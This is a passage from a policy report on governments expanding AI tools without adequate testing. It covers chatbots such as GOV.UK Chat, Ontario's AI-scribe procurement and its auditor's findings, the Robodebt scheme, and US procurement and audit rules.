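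The inspector general did not examine whether the answers were correct, and the later figures do not cover this either. Wagner (2026) reported in *Bisignano deflects customer service questions in congressional testimony* that Bisignano often tried to shout over Democratic members when lawmakers pressed him on customer service in June 2026. According to *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026), the agency's average speed of answer that fiscal year was 5.6 minutes, and the automated share of calls was 40%. Every field office caller now has an automated option too.

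### GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat answers questions using the pages of GOV.UK, the British government's main website. The Government Digital Service, which runs the site, first tested the chatbot in a small trial with invited users. In January 2024, two months before The Markup's report on New York, the service announced that the answers were not accurate enough for a site that people expect to be factual, and that a few were made up. It kept the chatbot off the open website, added controls on which questions the chatbot would answer, and began a larger but still limited trial with business users that November.

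The British team found the same kind of fault as New York's reporters did, but while few people were relying on the tool. Its decision was also easier because nobody had yet promised the public a finished service. Government Digital Service's *Download the GOV.UK app* (2025), a guidance page updated in February 2026, now presents GOV.UK Chat as part of the government's app. The app has a much wider audience than an invited trial, so the team should repeat its accuracy check on the app's version and publish the result beside that of the first trial.

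### How to test a public chatbot

More governments will need such tests. In September 2026 the US government opened a chatbot at America.gov, which the administration wants to make the main portal for federal services (Washenko, 2026, *There's now an official US government AI chatbot*).

A good test starts with a fixed set of questions. Most should come from what people already ask on phone lines and in website searches, spelling mistakes included. The testers then add questions where a wrong answer could lead someone to lose a home, a job or a benefit, and ask some of them in other languages. They should keep part of the set secret from the developers. Otherwise the developers can correct those particular answers without fixing the underlying fault, as may have happened in New York.

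To test a chatbot, experts write the correct answers before they see the chatbot's, and record the law and date behind each one. When the minimum wage goes up, someone has to update the answer and rerun the test. Canada's Auditor General used questions with known answers to check the tax agency's chatbot.

Testers also need to repeat each question, on different days and in different words. A tester who asks only once will usually miss a harmful answer that appears one time in ten. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from a chatbot benchmark by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, is about answers that change from one day to the next.

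The markers then need separate counts for wrong answers that do little damage and wrong answers that could do a lot. They should also put the same questions to staff, and to volunteers using the existing web pages, and mark all the answers without knowing where each came from. Suppose the results for 500 questions look like this (the figures are invented):

| | Correct | No useful answer | Wrong, little harm | Wrong, serious harm |
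|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 440 | 20 | 25 | 15 |
| Volunteers using the website | 360 | 125 | 10 | 5 |
| Staff on the phone line | 455 | 30 | 10 | 5 |

The chatbot gives three times as many seriously harmful answers as either alternative, but an agency that looked only at accuracy would launch it, because it is right 88% of the time and the volunteers only 72%. At MyCity's 1,100 questions a month, it would give about 33 seriously harmful answers. If most of them concern evictions and wages, the agency could send those topics to staff, let the chatbot handle the rest, and test again.

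The comparison with the website also guards against holding the chatbot to too high a standard. People who cannot find a page may guess, or ask a friend who is wrong, so a chatbot that makes some errors could still leave them better informed. Adams could have defended MyCity this way if the city had collected the evidence. The agency should decide before the test how many harmful answers are acceptable, and name an official who will keep the chatbot closed if it gives more.

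## Buying AI note-takers for doctors in Ontario

Ontario tested AI note-taking tools on recordings with known content before it approved them for doctors, and all 20 of the tools it approved made mistakes in the test. Officials therefore had better evidence than in most of the cases above. But accuracy counted for only 20 of the 530 points in the scoring, and a bidder could score zero on it and still be approved.

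### What an AI scribe does

An AI scribe records a conversation between a doctor and a patient, transcribes it and writes a medical note from the transcript. Some scribes also draft referral letters or summaries for patients. The doctor is supposed to correct the note before adding it to the patient's record.

An AI scribe has one advantage over the British tool that summarises asylum interviews, because the person who checks the note took part in the conversation. A doctor may well notice if the note lists a blood test that nobody ordered. But other doctors will read the note months later, with no memory of the visit to compare it with.

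### The 2024 trial

Ontario's health ministry paid for a trial of AI note-takers with family doctors and nurse practitioners. OntarioMD, an organisation that helps doctors use digital tools, led the trial, and researchers at Women's College Hospital in Toronto reported the results in the Centre for Digital Health Evaluation's *Clinical Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Automation Technology to Reduce Administrative Burden* (2024). The organisers chose 162 clinicians from nearly 1,000 volunteers to match the province's mix of practices, and randomly assigned each to one of three products for three months. The trial had no comparison group of clinicians working without an AI note-taker.

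| What the researchers measured | How | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Writing time per consultation | Nine clinicians in simulated consultations, with and without a scribe | 329 seconds without, 100 with |
| Administrative work | Survey of 152 clinicians, before and after | 14.3 hours a week before, 11.0 after |
| Satisfaction | Survey after the trial | 82% wanted to keep using a scribe |
| Accuracy in practice | Survey after the trial | 66% found the notes accurate; 49% agreed that any errors were minor |
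| Accuracy in the laboratory | Six products, four recorded consultations | No product was consistently free of errors |

The clinicians' estimate of more than three hours saved a week does not fit well with the laboratory result. The 152 clinicians used their scribes in 17,415 consultations, or about nine a week each over three months. At the laboratory saving of just under four minutes per consultation, that comes to about half an hour a week. Saving three hours would have required over 20 minutes per consultation. Real notes may take longer than simulated ones, and the usage logs may be incomplete, but the clinicians, who had volunteered because they wanted relief from paperwork, probably also overestimated the saving. *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (Glauser, 2026) cites a US study that found a saving of 16 minutes per eight hours of patient care, which would be about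 an hour and a quarter a week for the clinicians in the trial.

Accuracy got much less attention than time. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (Ha, 2025) describes the laboratory test, in which researchers compared each product's notes with notes written by doctors and rated them poor, good or excellent. "Excellent" meant only that a product did better than the others. All six products left things out, and one wrote "dog fracture" for "Colles fracture", a type of broken wrist. The product with the most subscribers, over 21,000, put words from an interruption into the patient's note. The researchers saw no errors in the names of medicines, but the recordings came from a public website, and Ha acknowledges that some vendors may have trained their products on such audio.

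The researchers did not check notes from real consultations against recordings, so the trial could not show how often doctors saved notes with serious mistakes. They recommended continuing evaluation. When OntarioMD released the results, the head of the Ontario Medical Association, which represents the province's doctors, urged the province to give every doctor a scribe.

### How the province scored the bidders

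According to OntarioMD, Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, opened a competition in November 2024 for a "vendor of record" list of pre-approved suppliers from which clinics and hospitals can buy at agreed discounts. The list took effect on 27 April 2025 for three years and named 20 vendors. At least 14 of them had not taken part in the trial, because even its laboratory tests covered only six products.

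Buyers could easily take the list of approved products for a mark of quality. Supply Ontario told clinicians in *Enhancing Patient Care* (2025) that the products met provincial requirements for clinical functions, security and privacy. Chandi Chandrasena, OntarioMD's chief medical officer, called the list "a curated selection" and mentioned documentation accuracy as one of the criteria, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *AI scribe Vendor of Record (VOR) program created for Ontario doctors* (2025).

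Ontario's auditor general, Shelley Spence, reconstructed the purchase in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government*, published on 12 May 2026. In the first stage, vendors declared that their own products met the mandatory requirements, such as security controls and complete notes. Those that did so went on to a second stage, where evaluators scored them out of 530. The shares below add up to 101% because of rounding.

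| Criterion | Maximum points | Share | Average of the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Privacy and legal controls | 120 | 23% | 83 |
| System security controls | 63 | 12% | 45 |
| Acceptance of the province's standard contract | 53 | 10% | 47 |
| Clinical format, such as note templates | 47 | 9% | 43 |
| Interface, training and pricing | 28 | 5% | 23 |
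| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |
| Independent security audit report | 20 | 4% | 7 |
| Threat and privacy assessments | 10 | 2% | 3 |
| Bias controls | 10 | 2% | 6 |
| Total | 530 | 101% | 405 |

Bidders needed 371 points to pass, and no criterion had a minimum score. A bidder that scored zero for accuracy, bias and system security could still get up to 437 points. If it also scored zero for the security report and the threat and privacy assessments, it could get up to 407. An average approved vendor would still have passed, with 387 points, if it had scored zero for accuracy and bias.

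Bidders could earn up to 159 points for their presence in Ontario, eight times as many as for accuracy. These points covered local partnerships, experience in the province, ownership and the location of the headquarters. The other criteria added up to 371 points, which was exactly the pass mark, so a bidder with no connection to Ontario needed full marks on all of them. The average approved vendor scored 269 on those criteria, so it needed at least 102 points for local presence to pass. A province may reasonably want suppliers that know its health system and can send someone to a clinic, but those qualities do not make notes more accurate.

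Heidi Health, a Melbourne company, was notably absent from the list. It claims to serve 53% of Australia's general practitioners, according to Canadian Healthcare Network's *AI scribe colossus from Down Under gains foothold in Canada* (2026). In an open letter to Canadian clinicians, Heidi called its exclusion "truly surprising". Its score is not public, so it may have failed for other reasons.

### The test on two simulated consultations

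Supply Ontario sent every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The vendors ran them through their products and returned the notes, and medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health, the agency that runs the health system, marked them. The Auditor General of Ontario reviewed the markers' comments on the 20 products that won approval:

- Nine invented content, such as a referral for therapy or a blood test that nobody had mentioned. Some notes included the statement "no masses found", although the recording contained nothing about masses.
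- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes, and six of them did so in both.

Every approved product made at least one of these kinds of mistake. The audit mentions no requirement for vendors to fix the faults and retake the test.

Two recordings are far too few to show that a scribe is safe. A product that makes a serious mistake in one consultation in five would still have a 64% chance of making none in two recordings. Even a perfect result would have ruled out only error rates above about 78%. But a test this small can still expose bad products, because a scribe that gets a drug wrong in one of two recordings is unlikely to make that mistake only once in a thousand consultations.

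All the products processed the same two conversations, so the result does not mean that 60% of consultations would produce a note with the wrong drug. One mumbled drug name could have caused most of the errors. Differences in the recordings or the products may also explain why the earlier laboratory test found no such errors. Supply Ontario could have settled the question by testing the products on 50 new recordings, including some in which the doctor or patient has a strong accent.

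The conditions favoured the vendors, who produced the notes in their own offices. They signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but nobody watched them do the work. Spence pointed out that a vendor could have processed the recordings several times and sent in the best version.

The purchasers also did not test for bias. Vendors only had to describe how they guarded against it, and approved vendors scored an average of 6 out of 10 for that description. In England, by comparison, the National Health Service told its organisations in April 2025 to use only scribes registered as medical devices with the national regulator, and it requires vendors to meet clinical standards on accuracy.

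### The missing security documents

AI note-taking companies handle recordings of patients discussing their illnesses, so buyers need to know how the companies protect those recordings. Bidders had to supply security documents or a date by which they would supply them. All 20 approved vendors declared that they had the necessary documents, but 11 provided none of the accepted independent audit reports or certificates, according to the Auditor General of Ontario. Five vendors, possibly among those 11, provided no threat or privacy assessments.

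When a vendor did supply an audit report, the evaluators checked whether it was on time and whether the auditor had noted any exceptions, but not whether it covered the risks of AI. They accepted the vendors' statements about storing data in Canada without verifying them.

Supply Ontario describes the process differently on the list's web page, *Tender-20123*, where it tells clinics that vendors "were required to provide" at least one recognised security certificate. Some vendors may have sent one after they won approval, but a doctor who read that page in 2025 would have assumed that evaluators had seen a certificate from every company.

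An approved list can still be better than none. In September 2024, before the list existed, a former hospital employee's AI transcription tool recorded a meeting about patients and sent the notes to current and former staff. Doctors who want a scribe will find one with or without a list, but a list can direct them to safer products if those products have actually been checked. Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two family doctors who use scribes themselves, consider the reliance on vendors' own statements a bigger failing than the invented content that made the headlines. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons to learn* (2026), they point out that the province had given physicians assurances about the approved products.

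### The identity check tested on 214 people

Ontario's procurement ministry also relied on a vendor's tests for a tool that the public will use directly. Its Document Verification Service, from the Canadian payments company Interac, will let people prove their identity online before they use government services. A user takes a live video, smiling or turning their head to show they are a real person, and the software compares their face with an identity document. The province expects to use it later for services such as social assistance.

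Ontario's AI Directive requires tests on data that represent the population. The vendor's 2022 test covered 214 people, and its own report called that group "too small". The vendor's 2023 test of whether the software could detect fakes included only people aged 18–30 and 51–70. According to the Auditor General of Ontario, the ministry did not challenge these limits and had no plan for better tests or for monitoring bias after launch.

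A group that makes up 5% of the population would have had about 11 members in a representative sample of 214. Even if the software had accepted all 11, it could still wrongly reject up to 24% of the whole group. For someone applying for social assistance, a rejection could delay money for food.

The auditors looked at this system before the ministry had announced a launch date, so there was still time to fix the problem. The ministry has since told them that it is introducing the service in phases, testing it with diverse users, and letting people prove their identity in person instead. The auditors have not verified this and plan to check in two years.

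### How officials and doctors replied

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for procurement, rejected the criticism of the scribes. He argued that the mistakes had come up only in testing and that the products were "not actually in operational use with doctors". CHCH's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* also reports Spence's reply that her own doctor had recently used a scribe during her appointment. Crawford was right that the test involved no real patients. But Supply Ontario had approved the same 20 products a year earlier, and he claimed that doctors using scribes were saving five to seven hours a week, about twice what the trial had found.

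Giancola and Vescera report in *How an approved medical transcription tool is linked to an AI-generated news website* that about 5,000 Ontario physicians were using an AI scribe by June 2026, and that the health minister's office knew of no reports of harm to patients. The lack of reports is weak reassurance, because a patient who gets the wrong treatment is unlikely to trace it to one line in a year-old note.

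Henry Li, an emergency physician in Edmonton, told Glauser that the tests dated from 2024 and that the models have improved a great deal since. He and others stressed that physicians must check every note, just as they check dictation or a medical student's work. Nihal Haque, a geriatrician in Toronto, said he had caught his AI scribe recording a patient from Iran as coming from Iraq, and another who had two drinks a week as not drinking.

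Li is probably right about the models, though running the approved products on new recordings would be an easy way to check. Review by doctors is a safeguard, but nobody has measured how well it works. Suppose 5,000 doctors each use a scribe nine times a week, as in the trial, and one note in 50 contains the wrong drug. If doctors catch 95% of those mistakes, about 45 wrong notes a week still go into patients' records. OntarioMD's guidelines tell doctors to review the notes, but the approved products did not have to make them confirm that they had.

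### What has changed since

Supply Ontario agreed to four of the auditor's five recommendations for it and accepted half of the fifth. It refused to give more weight to security, privacy, bias and accuracy, arguing that the mandatory requirements and scored criteria together already gave them enough. Nobody had verified the mandatory requirements, which weakens that argument. Supply Ontario did agree to set minimum scores in future AI purchases, which matters more than the weights because a vendor could then no longer make up for bad notes with points for having a local office. However, in its reply, it linked these minimums to security and privacy controls without mentioning accuracy.

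Most of the other promises also concern future purchases. Vendors will have to submit the results of bias tests, and Supply Ontario will "consider" live demonstrations and look into whether the software can require doctors to confirm that they have reviewed its notes. The main change for existing vendors is that their contracts now require an independent security report every year.

In January 2026, four months before the audit came out, Supply Ontario (2026) invited new vendors to apply to join the list, which had shrunk to 18. It barred existing vendors from applying, so they did not have to compete again. By June, the vendor profiles in Supply Ontario's *Tender-20123* covered 25 products. Heidi was one of the seven additions. Another new vendor advertises "SOC 2 readiness", which does not mean it has a SOC 2 security report. The profile for Snowflake, a product from the original list,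 describes a data and cloud service and does not mention medical notes.

Also in June, Giancola and Vescera reported on ADGScribe, which was on the original list and remains on it. Its website carried praise from two doctors whom the reporters could not find in any Canadian register and whose photographs appeared elsewhere under other names. The company did not respond to their questions. France Gélinas, the opposition's health spokesperson, wants the province to restart the purchase and make every vendor reapply. That would disrupt thousands of doctors. Repeating the accuracy test for all 25 products would address the most serious concern with much less disruption.

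Ontario's early work also influenced a national programme that offers up to 10,000 clinicians a free scribe for a year. The programme's organisers drew on it to build their own list of vendors, according to the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a think tank. The programme's evaluation, in Canada Health Infoway's *Benefits Evaluation Reports*, again found less administrative work and more timely notes. Critics are not convinced, and in December Pettigrew and Longhurst (2026), in *Patients should say no to AI "scribes" in Canadian health care*, urged patients to refuse the scribes.

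Supply Ontario's next big health purchase is a single electronic medical record system for primary care across the province. Raza and Spithoff want it to verify vendors' claims independently before that purchase begins. Doctors can stop using an AI scribe at any time, but they cannot easily leave the system that holds every patient's history, so a mistake in this purchase would be much harder to undo.

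## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In ten of the twelve cases below, a tool went into routine use without good evidence that it worked there. The exceptions are Amsterdam's fraud model and the first version of GOV.UK Chat.

| Case | What the trial measured | Check skipped or weakened | Who approved wider use | How the problem came to light | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
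| British asylum tools | Time saved, users' views, a sample of decisions | Specialists' review of every summary | Home Office, nobody named | Parliamentary questions, campaigners' information requests | All caseworkers have them |
| Canadian visa sorting | Time per file, agreement with officers | Impact assessment, published 45 months after the start | Immigration department | Academic interviews, the department's own documents | Sorts all visitor visa applications from abroad |
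| ICE face recognition app | Nothing published | Accuracy test, impact assessment | Not disclosed | Public AI inventory | In use |
| ICE licence plate tool | Nothing published | Impact assessment, independent review | Not disclosed | Revised inventory | Relabelled as a pilot |
| British housing benefit reviews | Share of reviews that changed an award | Comparison with random claims | DWP | Data released to campaigners | Hit rate fell by about half; still running |
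| Universal Credit advances model | Nothing published | Fairness tests before launch (no public results) | DWP, nobody named | National audit report | In use; DWP promised to retrain it |
| Rotterdam fraud model | Which algorithm was most effective in tests | Comparison with older methods | The city | City auditors, then journalists | Suspended in 2021 |
| Amsterdam fraud model | Number of investigations, hit rate, bias | None | Nobody | The city's own pilot | Stopped in 2023 |
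| New York chatbot | Users' opinions; in-house tests with few records | Accuracy test | Mayor's administration | Reporters' test questions | Closed in 2026 |
| US Social Security phone agent | Calls handled, waiting times | Clean-up of policy data, according to former officials | New agency leaders | Former officials, outside test calls | Extended to field offices |
| GOV.UK Chat | Accuracy of answers | None | Government Digital Service | The team's own trial | Held back, later put in an app |
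| Ontario AI scribes | Time saved, errors on a few recordings | Accuracy, worth 20 of 530 points | Supply Ontario | Provincial auditors | Still on the approved list |

### Five kinds of failure

Agencies failed in five main ways. Some did no evaluation, some measured only speed, some did not act on what they found, some wrote the assessment after launch, and some used a label that hid how they were using the tool. Most cases involve more than one of these failures.

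ICE's face recognition app is the clearest case of no evaluation, because ICE itself reported that it had not tested the matching models. New York's chatbot comes close, since the city could show its auditors only a one-page summary of its tests. The advances model fits less well because DWP published no test results from before the launch, so outsiders cannot tell whether it evaluated the model.

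The evidence on quality was thinner than the evidence on speed for the asylum tools, the visa tool, the Social Security phone agent and Ontario's scribes, and officials quoted the time figures when they defended or expanded the tools. Most of the tools did have some check on quality. The Home Office sampled decisions, Canadian officers check a tenth of the visa tool's approvals, and Ontario's researchers graded notes in a laboratory.

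Failing to act on findings is the most serious kind of failure, because somebody already knew about the problem. Supply Ontario approved 20 products although markers had found mistakes in the notes from all of them. New York kept its chatbot open after the mayor had acknowledged wrong answers. DWP kept running the advances model after finding that it worked poorly for some age groups. The older processes may have made mistakes too, but none of the three agencies published a comparison of those mistakes with the tool's.

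Late assessments have some value because outsiders can check them against later results. Canada at least published its assessment before the largest expansion, though only by three days. By then officers had relied on the tool for years, and anyone who recommended stopping would have been asking the department to dismantle a working process.

A misleading label can give an agency an excuse for errors or remove its duty to look for them, although it causes no errors by itself. ICE's licence plate tool is the only one in the table that an agency moved back to pilot status. More often the label stayed the same while use grew, as with New York's "beta" and, apparently, Rotterdam's "pilot".

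The housing benefit reviews fit none of the five kinds of failure well. DWP measured a real outcome and published it before expanding, but it had no random group of claims for comparison. Rotterdam's tests left out its older methods. These cases suggest a sixth kind, a pilot without a useful comparison. It is harder to spot than a missing evaluation because the agency has a favourable number to quote.

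### Who decided

Managers inside agencies seem to have made most of the decisions, but it is often unclear which managers. The agencies' published accounts do not name the person who approved routine use of the asylum tools, the advances model or either ICE tool. Elected politicians appear mainly when announcing or defending a tool, as Mayor Adams did in New York.

Budget decisions affected how widely tools were used more than which tools were chosen. DWP, for example, based the number of housing benefit reviews on its funding. Ontario is the only case in which a purchasing body in effect made the decision. No vendor approved any of these expansions, but Ontario's vendors ran the accuracy test on their own products.

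Unlike in most of the other cases, the people who received the results in Amsterdam and at the Government Digital Service could refuse to go further, and they did. Two cases are too few to prove that this made the difference, and both organizations also had little to lose by waiting, because few people yet depended on their tools.

Public records usually leave out what officials knew when they approved a tool. The record for Robodebt, an Australian debt-collection scheme, is much better because the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) could demand documents from the government. It received more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), which reprints the commission's overview.

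### Robodebt

Australia's human services department used Robodebt from 2015 to 2019 to recover what it believed were welfare overpayments. The scheme used a computer to apply a fixed rule and involved no AI, so the case helps separate problems with AI from problems with how governments expand programmes.

The department had long compared the income welfare recipients declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office, which turned up about 300,000 discrepancies a year. Officers investigated the 20,000 or so riskiest and asked employers for payroll records if necessary. Under Robodebt, recipients had to explain the discrepancy themselves. If they did not respond, or accepted the tax office's figure, the system spread the employer's total evenly over the period the employer had reported, often a whole year.

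Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job, claimed benefits and truthfully declared no income. Her employer reported A$26,000 for the year. The system would assume she had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, and could demand that she repay some of her benefits. Australian law bases benefits on what a person actually earns each fortnight.

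The department tried out the scheme on about 2,600 people in 2015. The acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about government bodies, later investigated and reported the results in *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017). Of the reviews, 69.6% produced a debt, averaging $2,546. Only 40% of people responded to the first letter, and half of those accepted the tax office's figure. So about 80% of reviews relied on an annual total that nobody had checked against payslips, although averaging that total over the year would have been accurate for people with steady wages.

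The pilot looked like a financial success, but it counted every debt it raised, whether or not the person owed it. It raised debts in 69.6% of reviews, averaging $2,546 each, or about $1,770 per review. The budget proposal had counted on $1.1 billion from 866,857 reviews, or about $1,270 per review. The published results include no comparison with payroll records, which the department had the legal power to demand. Only about 2% of people appealed, but officers had decided eight of those appeals by the final report and had changed or set aside the debt in seven.

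The royal commission called the pilot's results "alarming", according to *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, published online by the advocacy group Self Employed Australia. If the live scheme matched the pilot, 60% of reviews would lead to debts that were probably wrong. The pilot's results were a fairly good guide to the live scheme. By late January 2017, 76% of the people who had gone through the online system had debts based on averages.

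In late 2014, lawyers at the social services department, which was responsible for welfare policy, also warned officials that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Officials told ministers in February 2015 that the scheme would need new legislation. By early March they had written a budget proposal that left out averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary. A cabinet committee approved it on 25 March, as one of 51 proposals from the social services portfolio, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026).

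The pilot's final report is dated 25 August, five months after that approval and eight weeks after the department had started on 100,000 manual reviews. The department opened the online system to about 1,000 people in July 2016, and from September it sent 20,000 letters a week. The royal commission found that "no proper evaluation of the pilot or manual program had taken place". The department did not plan to test the screens with users until 2017.

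The online system also lost some of the protection of the manual stage, when staff had been catching mistakes, as they had with the asylum summaries. People who responded to a manual review spoke to an officer who could listen to an explanation and enter the right figures. The department deliberately left its compliance team's phone number out of the first online letters so that people would use the website. Glenn also noted that the 100,000 manual cases were generally higher-risk than the later ones, so the full rollout may have reached more people who owed nothing.

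Several outside bodies reviewed the scheme but did not stop it. Glenn recommended a comprehensive evaluation before any further expansion, but he accepted that the debts were accurate on the information the department had. Officials had given him a false explanation of the 2014 legal advice, and ministers then used his report as proof that the scheme was lawful. Members of an appeals tribunal set aside individual debts because averages could not prove them, and the department corrected those cases but kept the rule.

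The government stopped raising debts on averages alone in November 2019, after its most senior legal adviser found that averages could not prove a debt. It later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling $1.751 billion. The royal commission concluded in 2023 that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal".

The anti-corruption commission then examined six people whom the royal commission had referred to it. In March 2026 it found that two senior officials had engaged in corrupt conduct. One had misled colleagues in 2015 about the use of averaging, and the other had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four. One of them was Scott Morrison, the minister at the time, whom it cleared because he had relied on his department's assurances. It also thought that if officials had asked for competent independent legal advice, the scheme would very likely have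 gone ahead only with new legislation, if at all.

Nobody has established deception like this in the AI cases, so Robodebt should not serve as a model for all of them. It still followed a similar sequence. Officials approved the expansion before they had the pilot's final report, measured success by volume and removed human help at scale, even though the rule was simple enough to check against one person's payslips.

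### Pressures behind expansion

The Australian government budgeted for savings from Robodebt before it knew whether the scheme worked. In May 2015 it expected the package that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly from the scheme. A manager who reported that averaging produced false debts would also have been reporting a budget shortfall. The anti-corruption commission blamed a rushed timetable and unreasonable pressure on staff to deliver within the early cost estimates. The royal commission found that managers measured success by reviews completed and money saved. Among the AI cases, DWP's fraud work is the most similar, because each declined request counts as a saving. Amsterdam also projected savings from its model but stopped anyway.

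Pressure from backlogs is easier to sympathise with. Britain's asylum system and Social Security's phone line both had long queues. Delay harms people too, so waiting for perfect evidence is not harmless. But a backlog also makes time the obvious thing to measure, and a tool that speeds up wrong refusals may only move the queue to the appeal courts. Urgency also does not explain why the Home Office did no further comparison in the year between its pilot results and the launch of the summarising tool.

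National policy now also encourages speed. A US executive order of January 2025 is titled "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", and it led to budget office rules that make one official responsible for both certifying pilots and promoting AI. Such policies cannot be the main cause of the pattern, because Canada's visa tool, Rotterdam's model and Robodebt all started years before them.

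Evaluators and auditors usually could not stop a project. The Home Office's evaluators, Britain's National Audit Office and Amsterdam's Participation Council could criticise a tool but not block it. Agencies can also lose the staff who would do the testing. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that one research group at the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) lost 63 employees who had worked on AI full-time or part-time.

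### How common the pattern is

The best international evidence comes from EUROSAI, the association of European audit offices. For its *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), twelve national audit offices compared their governments' preparations for AI. Of the governments that answered the question, 56% (probably five of nine, judging by the percentages) had no mechanism for evaluating the results of AI projects. Of the six that described their performance measures, five tracked productivity or workload and two tracked accuracy.

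Seven of nine governments also reported that AI had made them more productive. If the same nine answered both questions, at least three reported gains but had no mechanism to measure results. The sample is small and the countries chose to take part, so the figures cannot be applied to governments in general. The figures also cover only whether a mechanism exists, and a country that has one may still exempt many of its tools.

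American audits go into more detail about a single agency. GAO counted 126 active AI uses at the IRS in June 2025, compared with 10 on its first list in August 2022. Some of the growth came from better counting, since 43 uses that began before the first list were added only to later ones. Of the 126 uses, 77 were still in development and 49 were in operation. For more than a quarter of them, the IRS did not record how the tool was supposed to benefit the agency, so an evaluator has no intended benefit to measure the results against.

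In September 2026 the IRS's inspector general reported that four of five AI use cases had no documents on testing to support their impact assessments, according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026). The IRS said it had checked its data but had not prioritized documenting the checks, so the missing documents do not prove that tests were skipped. The sample is also very small. Even if the inspector general chose the five cases at random, the true share without documents could be anywhere from 28% to over 99%. The IRS promised to finish impact assessments for its deployed high-impact tools by November, seven months after the federal deadline.

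The tax agency's chatbots resemble the phone agent at Social Security. *IRS Should Analyze Chatbot Applications, TIGTA Says* (Glover, 2026) reported that the inspector general recommended in June that the IRS develop a way to measure the accuracy of the chat tools it uses in tax collection. In its reply, quoted in CPA Practice Advisor's *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?*, the agency said the chat programme serves millions of taxpayers a year and acknowledged the findings on how it measures performance.

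The evidence on the Pentagon is weaker. Its officials told GAO they found it hard to test AI when buying it, but that does not show how many military tools went into use untested.

Agencies do drop AI tools, but they rarely explain why. By June 2025, the IRS had permanently retired nine AI uses and paused 14 more, while 49 were in operation. The public learned of DWP's abandoned prototypes only through released documents. Some of these tools may have failed a careful test, and others may have lost their funding or the one person who understood them.

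This secrecy also distorts any list of known cases, including the table above. Suppose 100 tools go into routine use and 20 work badly. If reporters and auditors uncover half of the bad ones and write about none of the good ones, the public sees ten failures and no successes. It would see the same ten failures if another 500 tools had also gone into use and worked well. The cases therefore help explain how expansions go wrong, but they cannot be used to estimate a failure rate.

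Official inventories could supply the missing total if they were complete, but GAO found that the IRS had left out several AI tools that contractors provided to help build criminal cases. In November 2022, the agency began work on a tool for spotting possible insider threats, but the tool did not appear on its internal list until June 2025.

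## What procurement and audit rules could require

A complete inventory would show how many AI tools agencies use, but only after they have started using them. To require evidence earlier, a rule has to apply when an agency still needs approval to buy, start using, expand or renew a tool. The US and the EU already have rules for most of these decisions. Several would have changed what happened in the cases above, but nearly all can be avoided.

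### Buying the tool

An agency can demand the most from a vendor before it signs the contract. Very cheap trials weaken this position, because staff start using the tool before anyone has made a real purchasing decision. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole US government, announced agreements that offered agencies AI assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at an introductory price of $1 or less per agency. US officials can normally spend up to $15,000 without comparing offers, which covers purchases at that price. Staff may already depend on the tool when the introductory price ends.

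Vendors also add AI that agencies did not order. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review of 13 AI purchases at four agencies, GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance and received a chatbot as an extra. GSA had not defined what the chatbot should do, so it had no set of requirements to test the chatbot against.

A small trial can still be a good way to buy, because officials can compare products before they commit to one. The managers of Maven, a US defence programme that uses AI to find potential targets in aerial and satellite images, told GAO that they gave several vendors relatively small contracts and tested the products before committing to larger ones. The Department of Veterans Affairs paid a company to develop a tool that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts. The department retired the tool in January 2023,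 before it entered routine use, because it did not improve enough on existing tools to justify its cost.

The Defense Department also has a special route from trial to full use. The U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects* lets it sign prototype agreements outside the normal purchasing rules, and a pilot of commercial technology counts as a prototype. If the department chose the participants competitively and they "successfully completed" the prototype, it can award them the production contract without a new competition. In July 2025 it signed agreements outside the normal rules with four leading AI companies, worth up to $200 million each.

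The safeguard therefore depends on what counts as completion. DAU's *Prototype Other Transactions*, a guide from the university that trains the department's buyers, lists three ways to qualify, and any one is enough:

- The project met its key technical goals.
- It satisfied the success measures in the agreement.
- It produced a "particularly favorable or unexpected result" that justifies production.

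The approving official certifies this in writing and can do so before the project ends. An official could use any of the three without comparing the product with existing methods or counting its errors in the field.

Each agreement must state its conditions for success, so a buyer could include an error limit measured on the department's own data. The third option would still let an official approve a product that missed the limit, on the basis of an unexpected result. Such a result is a better reason to run another trial than to skip one. For production awards above $100 million, a senior official must also find that the award is essential to critical national security objectives and notify Congress. That finding concerns the award's importance rather than the product's performance. The department committed over $16 billion to prototype agreements in the 2024 fiscal year, but GAO found that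 the department does not know to what extent they led directly to production awards.

Most other federal purchases of AI come under memorandum M-25-22, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). It covers contracts from tenders issued since 30 September 2025 and older contracts renewed since then. Buyers must test the products on offer "to the greatest extent practicable". When an agency evaluates a product independently, it must use test data it has defined itself. The data should be as close as possible to real cases, and the vendor should not be able to see them. An agency may let the vendor run the tests, but must then watch closely and demand results detailed enough for someone else to reproduce, if practicable.

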